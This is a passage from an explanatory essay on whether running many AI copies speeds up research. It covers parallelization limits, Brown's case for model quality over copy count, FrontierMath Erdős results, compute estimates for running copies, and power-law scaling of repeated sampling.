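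This limit gives me little comfort about the practical consequences, because four tenfold improvements in a year would still multiply efficiency by 10,000. But it does show how the shape of growth changes when there is a waiting time that extra copies can't remove.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the economy. In its model, advances in one research field help others, and higher output pays for more research. A simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change the result, provided that automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, which is about which tasks AI can do rather than whether a million AIs can do the same task together.

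### Trammell's objection

Every version of the growth equation above allows arbitrarily fast progress, given enough researchers. Even with a λ of 0.5, a trillion copies would work a million times as fast as one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't be right. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, and the article summarises a longer paper.

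He first contrasts making goods with making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can build a second identical factory and produce twice as many goods, but a research organisation that doubles its resources may make the same discovery twice. A second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing, because any number of people can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do and then combine the results.

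He then imagines a project to speed up production at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, but someone has to build it first.

The growth equation with any λ above zero wrongly implies that enough engineers could do the job in ten minutes, or even in one. This flaw hardly matters for small increases in staff, but it matters a lot for a million or a billion copies, because the whole argument for using that many depends on the part of the curve furthest from anything people have tried.

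Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology to the model. It covers the tools and methods that people or AIs use to divide work, carry out the parts, coordinate them and combine the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount this technology can absorb.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's tools allow at most 50,000 agents to work usefully on some project. With λ = 0.6, they make progress about 660 times as fast as one agent. In the ordinary model, a million agents would be about 4,000 times as fast as one. In Trammell's version, they would still be only about 660 times as fast, because the other 950,000 agents add nothing until the tools improve.

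His own example of such a tool is Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. The digests that OpenAI's staff passed between groups in the Navier–Stokes run seem to be another, since they spared thousands of agents from reading millions of messages. Without them, more agents might have repeated one another's mistakes.

### Running every experiment at once

An obvious reply is that, with enough chips, AI researchers could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, so they wouldn't need to work out what to try next.

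Trammell answers this by considering a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1. Such a model has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, a number with about three trillion digits. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

This rules out searching for a better AI by listing every possible set of weights, though hardly anyone would do that. A more sensible plan would be to run a few million promising experiments. Trammell's objections to that plan are more useful, though less dramatic.

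Parallel research is limited partly because experiments have serial steps. Some of the calculations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more training runs at once but can't make each run arbitrarily short. Under Amdahl's law, a related rule for computer programs, the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits the total speedup.

The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, decide how many copies should follow each one, learn from the results and combine the parts that work. Getting better at this is itself a research problem. Adding copies doesn't automatically solve it, and the copies that work on it face the same limits as the rest.

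### How fast the limit could rise

Trammell doesn't claim that the limit on technology is permanent. Better tools can raise it, and robots from an improved factory might help rebuild the next one much faster. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the limit rises quickly enough.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags behind research effort but still improves faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. But if it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate, say from 10% to 30% a year, after which the rate would stay constant.

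Here he disagrees with Forethought. He accepts its comparison of growth rates as evidence. If software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, his model wouldn't produce an explosion on fixed chips either. But he thinks a favourable comparison leaves the question open. He suspects that past progress usually depended more on the number of researchers than on how well they could work together, so data from that period is weak evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful and coordination limits progress.

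I find this objection a convincing reason to distrust forecasts that extend the old equation to a billion researchers, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. Everything Trammell says is compatible with a limit of either 100,000 or 100 million useful agents, and those limits would have very different consequences. The length of time matters too. A billion copies given one day have to work with roughly the tools they start with, but over ten years they could improve those tools many times.

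He also gives reasons to expect AI researchers to do better than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of education. He expects this could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. The copies also presumably won't leave to start a competing company.

AI copies currently think much more alike than the members of a human team do, but they could eventually think more variously. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In contrast, thinking alike would have done no harm in Witten's example of ten Balabans. Neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so Trammell thinks developers who invest enough should be able to make their AI researchers differ from one another.

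In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, he said that assuming a constant λ could even be too pessimistic about AI. Large human projects are inefficient partly because each person has only a faint idea of what the others are doing, though language, writing and the internet have gradually helped. AI developers might be able to go further by building one larger, fully integrated mind instead of several separate workers. Estimates of λ from human teams would then underestimate the gain from extra computing power.

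### Measuring it

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. For example, the agents could try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train.

It is important that both groups work for the same length of time, because ideas get harder to find as research goes on. If 100 agents work for a week and 10,000 work for a year, a disappointing result from the larger group might only mean that it had used up the easy improvements. Even if both groups work for a week, the larger one may still get further into the hard ideas, so the experiment would need careful design to separate this effect from any limit on parallel research.

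If four times as many agents consistently made twice as much progress, λ would be 0.5. If adding agents beyond some number stopped increasing progress, that would be evidence of Trammell's limit. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how far the limit moved.

His longer paper also suggests a cheaper approach, looking back at the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT training. If most of them work independently of each other, a large team could have found them all at the same time. If many became useful only once earlier ones were in place, people probably had to find them in order, and a million copies would have had to as well.

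## The case that the model matters more than the number of copies

Some researchers think the number of copies gets too much attention. In their view, running more copies mostly produces a result the model would have reached anyway, only sooner, and doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one.

### Brown on the Navier–Stokes result

Noam Brown of OpenAI is especially well placed to argue that the model matters more than the number of copies. He helped develop o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and now works on multi-agent systems, the field's name for teams of copies. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast shortly after OpenAI's 10,000 agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," Brown said, as quoted in Understanding AI. He mostly credited the very powerful model OpenAI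 had trained.

He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. The comparison would cost so much that OpenAI never ran it. 许's Chinese translation of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, includes more of the reasoning. OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with a single agent either, and one such run would be only one data point. Careful experiments with 64, 128 or 256 agents are feasible, but measuring what 10,000 agents add over 1,000 would be very hard.

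So the 10% is the judgement of someone who could see the run from the inside, and nobody has measured it. Brown's position makes it harder to know how much weight to give that judgement. He researches teams of agents, so he had a reason to emphasize their role, but he didn't. However, he works for OpenAI, which made the model and benefits from the explanation that its model is very powerful. OpenAI also sells teams of agents, and made them a main product line at its developer conference twelve days after the interview appeared, according to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (林, 2026).

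Brown's own forecast poses a slight problem for his argument. He measures a model's mathematical ability by how long people need for the hardest problems it can solve. He says this time has grown about tenfold a year, from five seconds for school word problems to about 100 minutes for olympiad problems at gold-medal level. On that trend, he expected a Millennium Prize problem to be solved in about 2028. The result came at least a year early. The new model may have been far above the trend, as he would presumably say, or the 10,000 agents may have helped more than he thinks.

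### How much waiting the copies save

Brown describes a team of agents as a way to give a problem more thinking without a longer wait. Sharing the work is less efficient, though, because no single agent has the whole context. On some benchmarks, he says, four agents running GPT-5.6 finish in half the time one agent takes, at twice the price. That speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the economists' growth model, the bottom of Ord's range for teams of agents.

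If the same λ held for 10,000 agents, which nobody has shown, they would work 100 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed about a year to do what the Navier–Stokes team did in 88 hours, and 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 days. With a λ of 0.7, one agent would have needed about six years and 1,000 agents about 18 days. These figures are rough, partly because the real team grew during the run, but they suggest that 1,000 agents could have done "nearly as well" in the sense that OpenAI would have waited another week or two.

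Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 are consistent with this view. Understanding AI reports that 100 agents were far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

It's less clear that one copy would have reached the same result "anyway". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than the 130 billion tokens that the Navier–Stokes agents generated. A lone copy working for a year would have to leave itself notes and reread them, and it might lose track of its earlier work. The study from Microsoft and Berkeley also provides some evidence against Brown. Teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only the team ever finished.

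### What a better model is worth in copies

Improving the model can matter more than adding copies because, when the chance of success per attempt (p) is small, coverage depends mainly on N × p, where N is the number of attempts. A model that raises p from one in a billion to one in a thousand therefore increases coverage about as much as running a million times more copies.

A millionfold increase in p sounds like an enormous improvement, but on a long problem it can come from a fairly modest one. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it:

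p = (chance of getting one step right)^100

A model that gets each step right 81% of the time completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 93%, it succeeds about once in 1,400, so the 12-point improvement reduces the number of copies needed by a factor of about a million.

The copies do much better if something can check each step separately. The weaker model can then try each step up to five times and continue from a correct attempt. All five attempts fail only about once in 4,000 steps, so the model completes the whole proof 98% of the time with at most 500 attempts. The better model's advantage is therefore largest when errors can be detected only at the end.

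This calculation assumes that wrong steps happen by chance. If the weaker model can never get one of the steps right because it lacks the necessary idea, then p is zero and a billion copies will all fail. Brown gives a similar example in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*. He says that developers couldn't get GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to improve by spending more on its thinking, even with a budget of $10 million.

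Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that models' performance depends more on inference compute as they become more capable. That makes dividing the credit between the model and the number of copies a bit artificial. The same 10,000 agents might have achieved nothing with an older model, and a single copy of the new model might not have finished yet.

### Sixty-eight open problems on the same budget

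The best public test of model quality on unsolved problems is Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who assessed the Cycle Double Cover proof, maintains a catalogue of them. Bloom picked the 68 he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open. To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, which leaves little doubt about which attempts succeeded. Each model made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

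GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Astra's two solved problems against the other models' zero are weak evidence by themselves, because if Astra and one other model were equally good and had two successes between them, both would be Astra's about a quarter of the time. The repeat attempts are much more convincing. Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other models failed all eight of their combined attempts at those problems.

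GPT-5.6 Sol, the older OpenAI model, solved nothing, even though its $300 budget bought roughly twice as much text as Astra's. The budgets were equal, but Astra costs about twice as much per token, according to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Every model could also hand parts of its work to subagents. In an earlier test on conjectures about integer sequences, an agent with subagents, persistent memory and a to-do list did no better than a plain agent with minimal tools.

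### What the extra money bought

Epoch AI also ran Astra again several times, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five of the problems across all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
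| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

So spending more did produce more results, including a solution to Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets like 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra showed that it need not be.

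But spending eleven times as much money produced only two and a half times as many solutions, and running more copies may not explain even that increase. Astra never solved any of the three additional problems for less than $300, so longer attempts seem to have mattered as well as repeated ones.

Epoch AI accidentally tested the effect of a larger budget because it didn't yet know Astra's prices when it ran the benchmark. The failed attempts continued until they had cost $545 to $572, nearly double the intended budget. The extra spending produced one more solution, a $405 disproof of problem 1, which Epoch AI left out of the score.

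The table also shows where copies are useful. On problems 74 and 126, one attempt was enough, and the other attempts mostly solved the same problem again. On 548 and 571, where Astra seems to succeed about a third of the time, ten attempts would have about a 98% chance of solving each problem. On the other 56 problems, 172 failures suggest that the average chance of success per attempt is below about 2%. These results don't show whether the chance on a particular problem is 1% or one in a billion. At 1%, 300 attempts would probably solve it, at a cost of around $300,000. At one in a billion, the only practical plan is to wait for a better model.

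Wider progress since then has been quick. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs, which the company attributed to the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes result. A batch of problems was solved when a newer model arrived, which looks like strong support for Brown, but to confirm this outsiders would need to know how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggests that mathematicians adopt the standards of experimental science and require a detailed account of how the agents were used.

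A better model also costs money to build. Astra solved ten open problems for about $2,000 in August, but thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out that the full price would include the failed attempts and a share of the cost of developing Astra. A developer that wants to solve only one problem may find it cheaper to run more copies of the model it already has. If it has thousands of problems to solve, the better model is probably cheaper, because the training cost is spread across all of them.

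### When speed turns into capability

People who put more weight on the number of copies can reply, much as Bostrom did, that copies can help build a better AI even if they only save time. The agents themselves get no smarter, as Understanding AI puts it, but the next model does. Running more copies now then raises p for every later copy.

Suppose a developer produces two new model generations a year, and each raises the chance of solving some problem tenfold. After a year, the chance is 100 times higher. If teams of copies make the research three times as fast, the developer gets through six generations in that year, and the chance is a million times higher. For that problem, tripling the speed of research helps as much as running 10,000 times as many copies.

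Brown takes this possibility seriously but expects that waiting for experiments will slow it down, a limit that barely applies to mathematics. He considers even a threefold speedup enormous, though he doesn't rule out tenfold. He also thinks current models lack research taste (the ability to pick promising directions), which copying a model doesn't add. But he notes that an AI could be bad at many things and still start this process if it were good at building a better learner.

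Naam is more doubtful. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

If Brown is right about single problems and the reply is right about research, a developer with a million copies should use them to build the next model and then give that model its hardest problem, rather than have the copies work on the problem directly.

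### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could learn a lot by varying the model and the number of copies separately. They could start fairly cheaply by giving GPT-5.6 Sol 100 attempts at each of Epoch AI's problems 74 and 126, with the same $300 limit per attempt. That would cost at most $60,000, less than a third of what Epoch AI has already spent. The proofs are now public, but Sol's training ended before they existed, and it has no internet access during the test.

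If Sol solved problem 74 in three attempts out of 100, about 100 copies of Sol would be as good as one copy of Astra on that problem. A hundred copies are easy to run, so this result would support the case for using more copies. If Sol failed every time, one copy of Astra would probably be worth more than 100 copies of Sol, and researchers could continue to 1,000 attempts to see whether Sol ever succeeds.

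A second experiment would use only the newer model. It would compare a large team working for a few days with a single agent that runs until it stops making progress. Brown has proposed judging models by curves of performance against computing power, and each run would give one curve. If the single agent eventually reached the team's score, the team would only have saved time. If the single agent levelled off at a lower score with plenty of budget left, that would show the team could do something one copy couldn't.

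## How many copies the available computers can run

Many organisations could afford a hundred attempts at a problem, but a million or a billion copies would need more chips than most of them have. The number that can run at once comes from a short calculation:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

### From chips to copies

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and each newer chip counts as more than one H100.

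Meta trained its Llama 3 models on clusters of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second running the 70-billion-parameter version. If each copy writes 30 tokens a second, one chip can run 67 copies and the whole cluster can run 1.6 million. At 40 tokens a second, the cluster can run 1.2 million.

One chip can serve dozens of copies because reading the weights takes longer than calculating with them. To produce a token, the chip has to read every weight from its memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, and 70 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so a single copy could write at most about 48 tokens a second. Most of the chip's capacity for arithmetic would then go unused. But the chip can use each weight it reads to calculate the next token for many copies.

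### Why a training cluster can run so many

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token it writes. If the model has W weights and trained on D tokens, the computing power used in training could instead produce:

6 × W × D ÷ (2 × W) = 3 × D tokens

The computing power used to train a model can produce about three times as many tokens as the model trained on, regardless of the model's size. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same computing power would produce about 45 trillion. A copy writing 30 tokens a second without a break produces just under a billion tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens is enough for about 48,000 copies to run for a year, or far more for a few days.

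In practice, chips do less useful arithmetic per second when running a model to write text than when training one, which lowers the number of copies they can run. But developers now also use a great deal of computing power for further training after the first stage, sometimes more than they used for that stage. This raises the number of copies, because the finished model takes no more computing power to run.

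### What brings the number down

The figure of 1.6 million is a high estimate, partly because it assumes a 70-billion-weight model, which is small for a cluster of that size. The largest Llama 3 model has about 400 billion weights, and at the same efficiency the cluster could run only about 280,000 copies of it.

Memory is a tighter limit. Copies can share the model's weights, but each needs its own KV cache, a record of the text it has read and written so far. For the smaller Llama 3 model, this cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, or 33 gigabytes for a copy with 100,000 tokens in its context. The 24,000 chips have 1.9 million gigabytes of memory in total, enough for fewer than 60,000 such copies even if the weights took up no space. Fitting 1.6 million copies would limit each to about 3,600 tokens, a few pages of text.

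Newer models store the record more compactly, and copies that start from the same long document can share the part of the record that covers it. Still, a very large future model might need a terabyte of memory per copy. A million copies would then need about 12.5 million H100s for memory alone.

Longer reasoning also reduces the number of copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that if better performance requires more inference compute per copy, a developer can run fewer copies at once. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before each answer completes a tenth as many tasks on the same chips, and the longer text takes up more memory. The report adds that the best systems may use many orders of magnitude more inference compute than weaker ones. The first AI to match human experts might therefore be available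 only in modest numbers, even if versions that need less compute follow soon afterwards.

### How much work the copies do

A count of copies doesn't say how much they get done. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI can already do. It went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used around 44% of it to run models, which comes to 480,000 H100-equivalents.
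2. If those chips reached 5% to 30% of their theoretical peak, they could do about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day.
3. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used between 50 billion and 300 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was sending around four billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that makes about 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for business customers' software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

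The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI used a figure of about 380 words a minute for human thought, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI could deploy about 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 might need more tokens than that to do the same work. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could deploy only 2.4 to 24 million AI workers.

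Combining the two methods, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is so wide that the median deserves little weight by itself. The estimate may also miss the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts their computing power at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own. If that held in 2025, OpenAI's models had over 50% more computing power to run on, because all of Microsoft's share goes to running them, while only part of OpenAI's fleet does.

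Milkweed's *Compute as People* bases its estimate on prices instead of tokens. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did work that takes humans 13 hours, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so half an hour on one chip buys an hour of expert work, but only on tasks the models can do. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's installed chips came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. Running AI on all of them would do as much work as 8 million people working at once, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

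Milkweed concludes that even an AI able to do all knowledge work could add only about 1% to the workforce. This is somewhat low, because chips can run all day. Measured in eight-hour working days, the same output equals the work of 24 million people, or 2.4% of the workforce.

These estimates are easier to compare per chip because they cover such different numbers of chips. The table is in workers running 24 hours a day, so each of Epoch AI's eight-hour workers counts as a third of a worker.

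| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents | Copies or workers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 copies at 30 tokens a second | 24,000 | 67 copies |
| Epoch AI's median | 480,000 | 5 workers |
| Milkweed's price comparison | 4 million | 2 workers |
| Arithmetic compared with the human brain | 480,000 | 0.2 workers |

The last row, which Epoch AI includes for comparison, uses an older method that divides the available computing power by a guess at the brain's computing power. A guess of 10^15 operations a second gives about 100,000 workers.

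The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 300, mostly because one counts streams of text and the other counts the equivalent number of people. A copy of Llama 3 writing 30 tokens a second is much less useful than a human researcher, so a company that could run "millions of AIs" may not get the output of millions of people.

### Whose chips count

The estimate also depends on which chips are included. *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies there will be of the first AGI, meaning an AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. The paper includes only the chips used to train that AGI, on the grounds that competitors will be using the others and that a government might forbid running the AGI anywhere else.

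One reader objected that a company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid every ordinary customer for rented chips, then spend its earnings on renting more. Two companies with such AIs would bid against each other, but the chips would run such an AI whoever won. Others replied that owners have already committed many chips under long contracts, and that customers would need time to start paying for the AI's work. So the training cluster is a reasonable guide to how many copies could run in the first few weeks, and the world's chips become more relevant after a year or two.

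The same discussion includes a much larger estimate from 2022 by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. He expected the computing power that trained the first human-level AI to be enough to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". That is thousands of times the 48,000 copy-years from Llama 3's training, so it assumes either a far larger training run or copies that need much less computing power.

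For a single hard problem, the most relevant number is how many chips one organisation can divert from other work for a few days. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

### The Navier–Stokes run with more agents

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations is a real example to extrapolate from. Its 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million each, or about 41 a second. The team began much smaller, so agents that worked for the whole run probably wrote more than this average.

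OpenAI hasn't published a price for the model. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from the whole effort, including the other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, $50 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million. This fits an Axios report that OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars".

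The number of chips a larger team needs depends on how much computing each token takes. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 implies about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's price, so OpenAI's newer models may need up to five times as much computing per token. The table shows the chips needed at GPT-5's computing per token and at five times that amount, for agents that write at the same pace for the same 88 hours.

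| Agents | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million | 900 to 4,500 |
| 1 million | 13 trillion | $650 million | 90,000 to 450,000 |
| 1 billion | 13 quadrillion | $650 billion | 90 to 450 million |

A million agents would be expensive but possible for a leading developer. By the high estimate, they would use nearly all the computing power that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had for running models in 2025. They would do as much work in 88 hours as the original 10,000 agents would do in a year, if the extra agents were just as useful.

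Running a billion agents for 88 hours would cost $650 billion, nearly as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026 (about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware). Their investment buys buildings and chips that last for years, whereas the $650 billion would pay for only 88 hours of computing. Nobody could buy that much computing anyway, because even the low estimate of what the run requires, 90 million H100-equivalents, is more than 20 times the world total that Milkweed uses for the end of 2024.

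Electricity would be a problem too. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 90 million would need up to 63 gigawatts, not counting cooling. That is about an eighth of average electricity use in the United States. Newer chips do more work per watt and would need less power, but they would still fill dozens of the gigawatt-scale data centres that companies are now building.

### What the price leaves out

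The cost figures cover only what the agents write, and agents usually read far more than they write. In an earlier test that Milkweed cites, agents doing AI research tasks read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in each eight-hour run, a ratio of 58 to 1. If the Navier–Stokes agents had the same ratio, they read about 7.5 trillion tokens. Even at a tenth of the price of output, the reading would add $38 million, several times the cost of all the writing.

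Reading probably cost much less than this. Most of what an agent reads at each step is text it has already processed, and the chips can reuse the stored record instead of processing it again. OpenAI's phrase "millions of dollars" also suggests a total below $44 million. With a million agents, though, reading could grow faster than writing, because each agent would have many more messages it might need to see.

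List prices can also be higher or lower than what OpenAI spends to run its internal model. They normally include a profit, which OpenAI doesn't pay on its own chips. But the internal model is more capable than Astra and may need more computing per token. While chips are working on a mathematics problem, OpenAI also can't use them to serve customers or train the next model, and that loss doesn't appear on any bill.

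### How fast the ceiling is rising

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a growth rate of tenfold per year, which combines three trends. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply to a little over 11, which they round down to ten.

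They then imagine an AI of roughly human ability that needs so much computing power that only 1,000 copies can run at first. If the number grew tenfold each year, after five years there could be 100 million copies, or a million running a hundred times as fast. Hardware growth alone would bring the number to only about 740,000, so most of the increase depends on algorithms continuing to improve. They also cite a faster estimate from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which the number of AIs grows about 25-fold a year.

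The $725 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 is 1.77 times what they spent in 2025, well short of the forecast 2.5 times, although not all of it goes on AI chips. With 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, it buys about 2.7 times as much new computing power as the 2025 spending did. Genewein and colleagues warn that chips can be busy moving data to and from memory or between one another for much of the time, so faster processors don't always produce proportionally more text.

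Milkweed says the stock of chips doubles each year. At that rate, the world would have 90 million H100-equivalents in about the middle of 2029. Genewein and colleagues' hardware figures imply 3.75-fold yearly growth, which would move that date up to spring 2027. The stock would reach 450 million some time between 2028 and 2031, depending on the growth rate. Even then, running a billion agents would take all of the chips.

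The change seems more dramatic when measured by prices. In less than two years, the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from about $40 to $0.10. Milkweed extrapolates from a slower trend, in which prices fall tenfold each year, and finds that the available computing power would match 1% of the world's knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027.

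But those prices fell for a fixed level of ability. The price of OpenAI's newest model rose from $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025 to $50 for Astra in 2026, so a budget that paid for five copies of the best model in 2025 would pay for only one a year later. If computing per token rose as much as the price, 3.75 times as many chips would run fewer copies of Astra than the original chips could run of GPT-5.

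The Google DeepMind example of 100 million copies assumes that the model stops improving for five years, so all the extra computing power goes into running more copies of it. So far, developers have used much of the growth in computing power to build larger models and let them reason for longer, so there may never be 100 million copies of the same model. For a very hard problem, someone in 2027 will probably have to choose between a huge number of copies of an old model and far fewer copies of a new one.

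## How much each further independent attempt adds

Running a huge number of copies is worth the money only if later attempts find things earlier ones missed. Researchers have measured this by giving one model the same problem thousands of times and counting the successes.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Most later work builds on the 2024 experiment in *Large Language Monkeys*. Brown and colleagues used five collections of problems: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), mathematical statements to prove in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real issues from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, two versions of Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is long, a DeepSeek model made 250. All the copies got the same prompt and had no access to each other's work,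 so their attempts differed only through random token sampling.

Coverage rose on all five collections. The researchers also tried smaller models on two of them, and the table includes some of those results.

| Problems | Model | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.44% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia 160M | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
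| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| CodeContests | Gemma 2B | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

At the time, the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger models. Repeated attempts with a weak model could also be cheaper. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of issues for about $11 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39.

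For most models and tasks, the researchers could describe coverage c after k attempts with what they call an exponentiated power law:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two Llama 3 figures for MATH has a b of about −0.54 and would reach 99.87% at a million attempts. Some results didn't fit well, including the same model's results on the Lean problems.

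These coverage figures are achievable only if someone can pick out the correct attempts. GSM8K and MATH have no automatic check apart from the answer key, so the researchers tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a second model scored highest, and combining the two. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts. While coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, the method that gained the most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that voting levels off because it settles on the model's most common answer, and if that answer is wrong, further attempts make it win more reliably.

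Some of the coverage may also be luck, because a model with 10,000 tries can guess a short numerical answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but only 15 of the 105 came from problems the model got right at most 10% of the time. They didn't check solutions to MATH problems, where guessing would matter more.

### Why coverage follows a power law

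On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much faster than these curves suggest. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the curves follow a slower power law because they average over problems of very different difficulty.

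After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those where p, the chance of success per attempt, is below about 1/k. Suppose the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to x^α. Then the unsolved share after k attempts is proportional to (1/k)^α. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result by integrating over all values of p. If the density of problems near p = 0 is C × p^(α−1), then for large k:

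1 − coverage ≈ C × Γ(α) × k^(−α)

The gamma function Γ(α) is a constant here. When coverage is close to 100%, this curve is nearly the same as the exponentiated power law, with α in place of −b.

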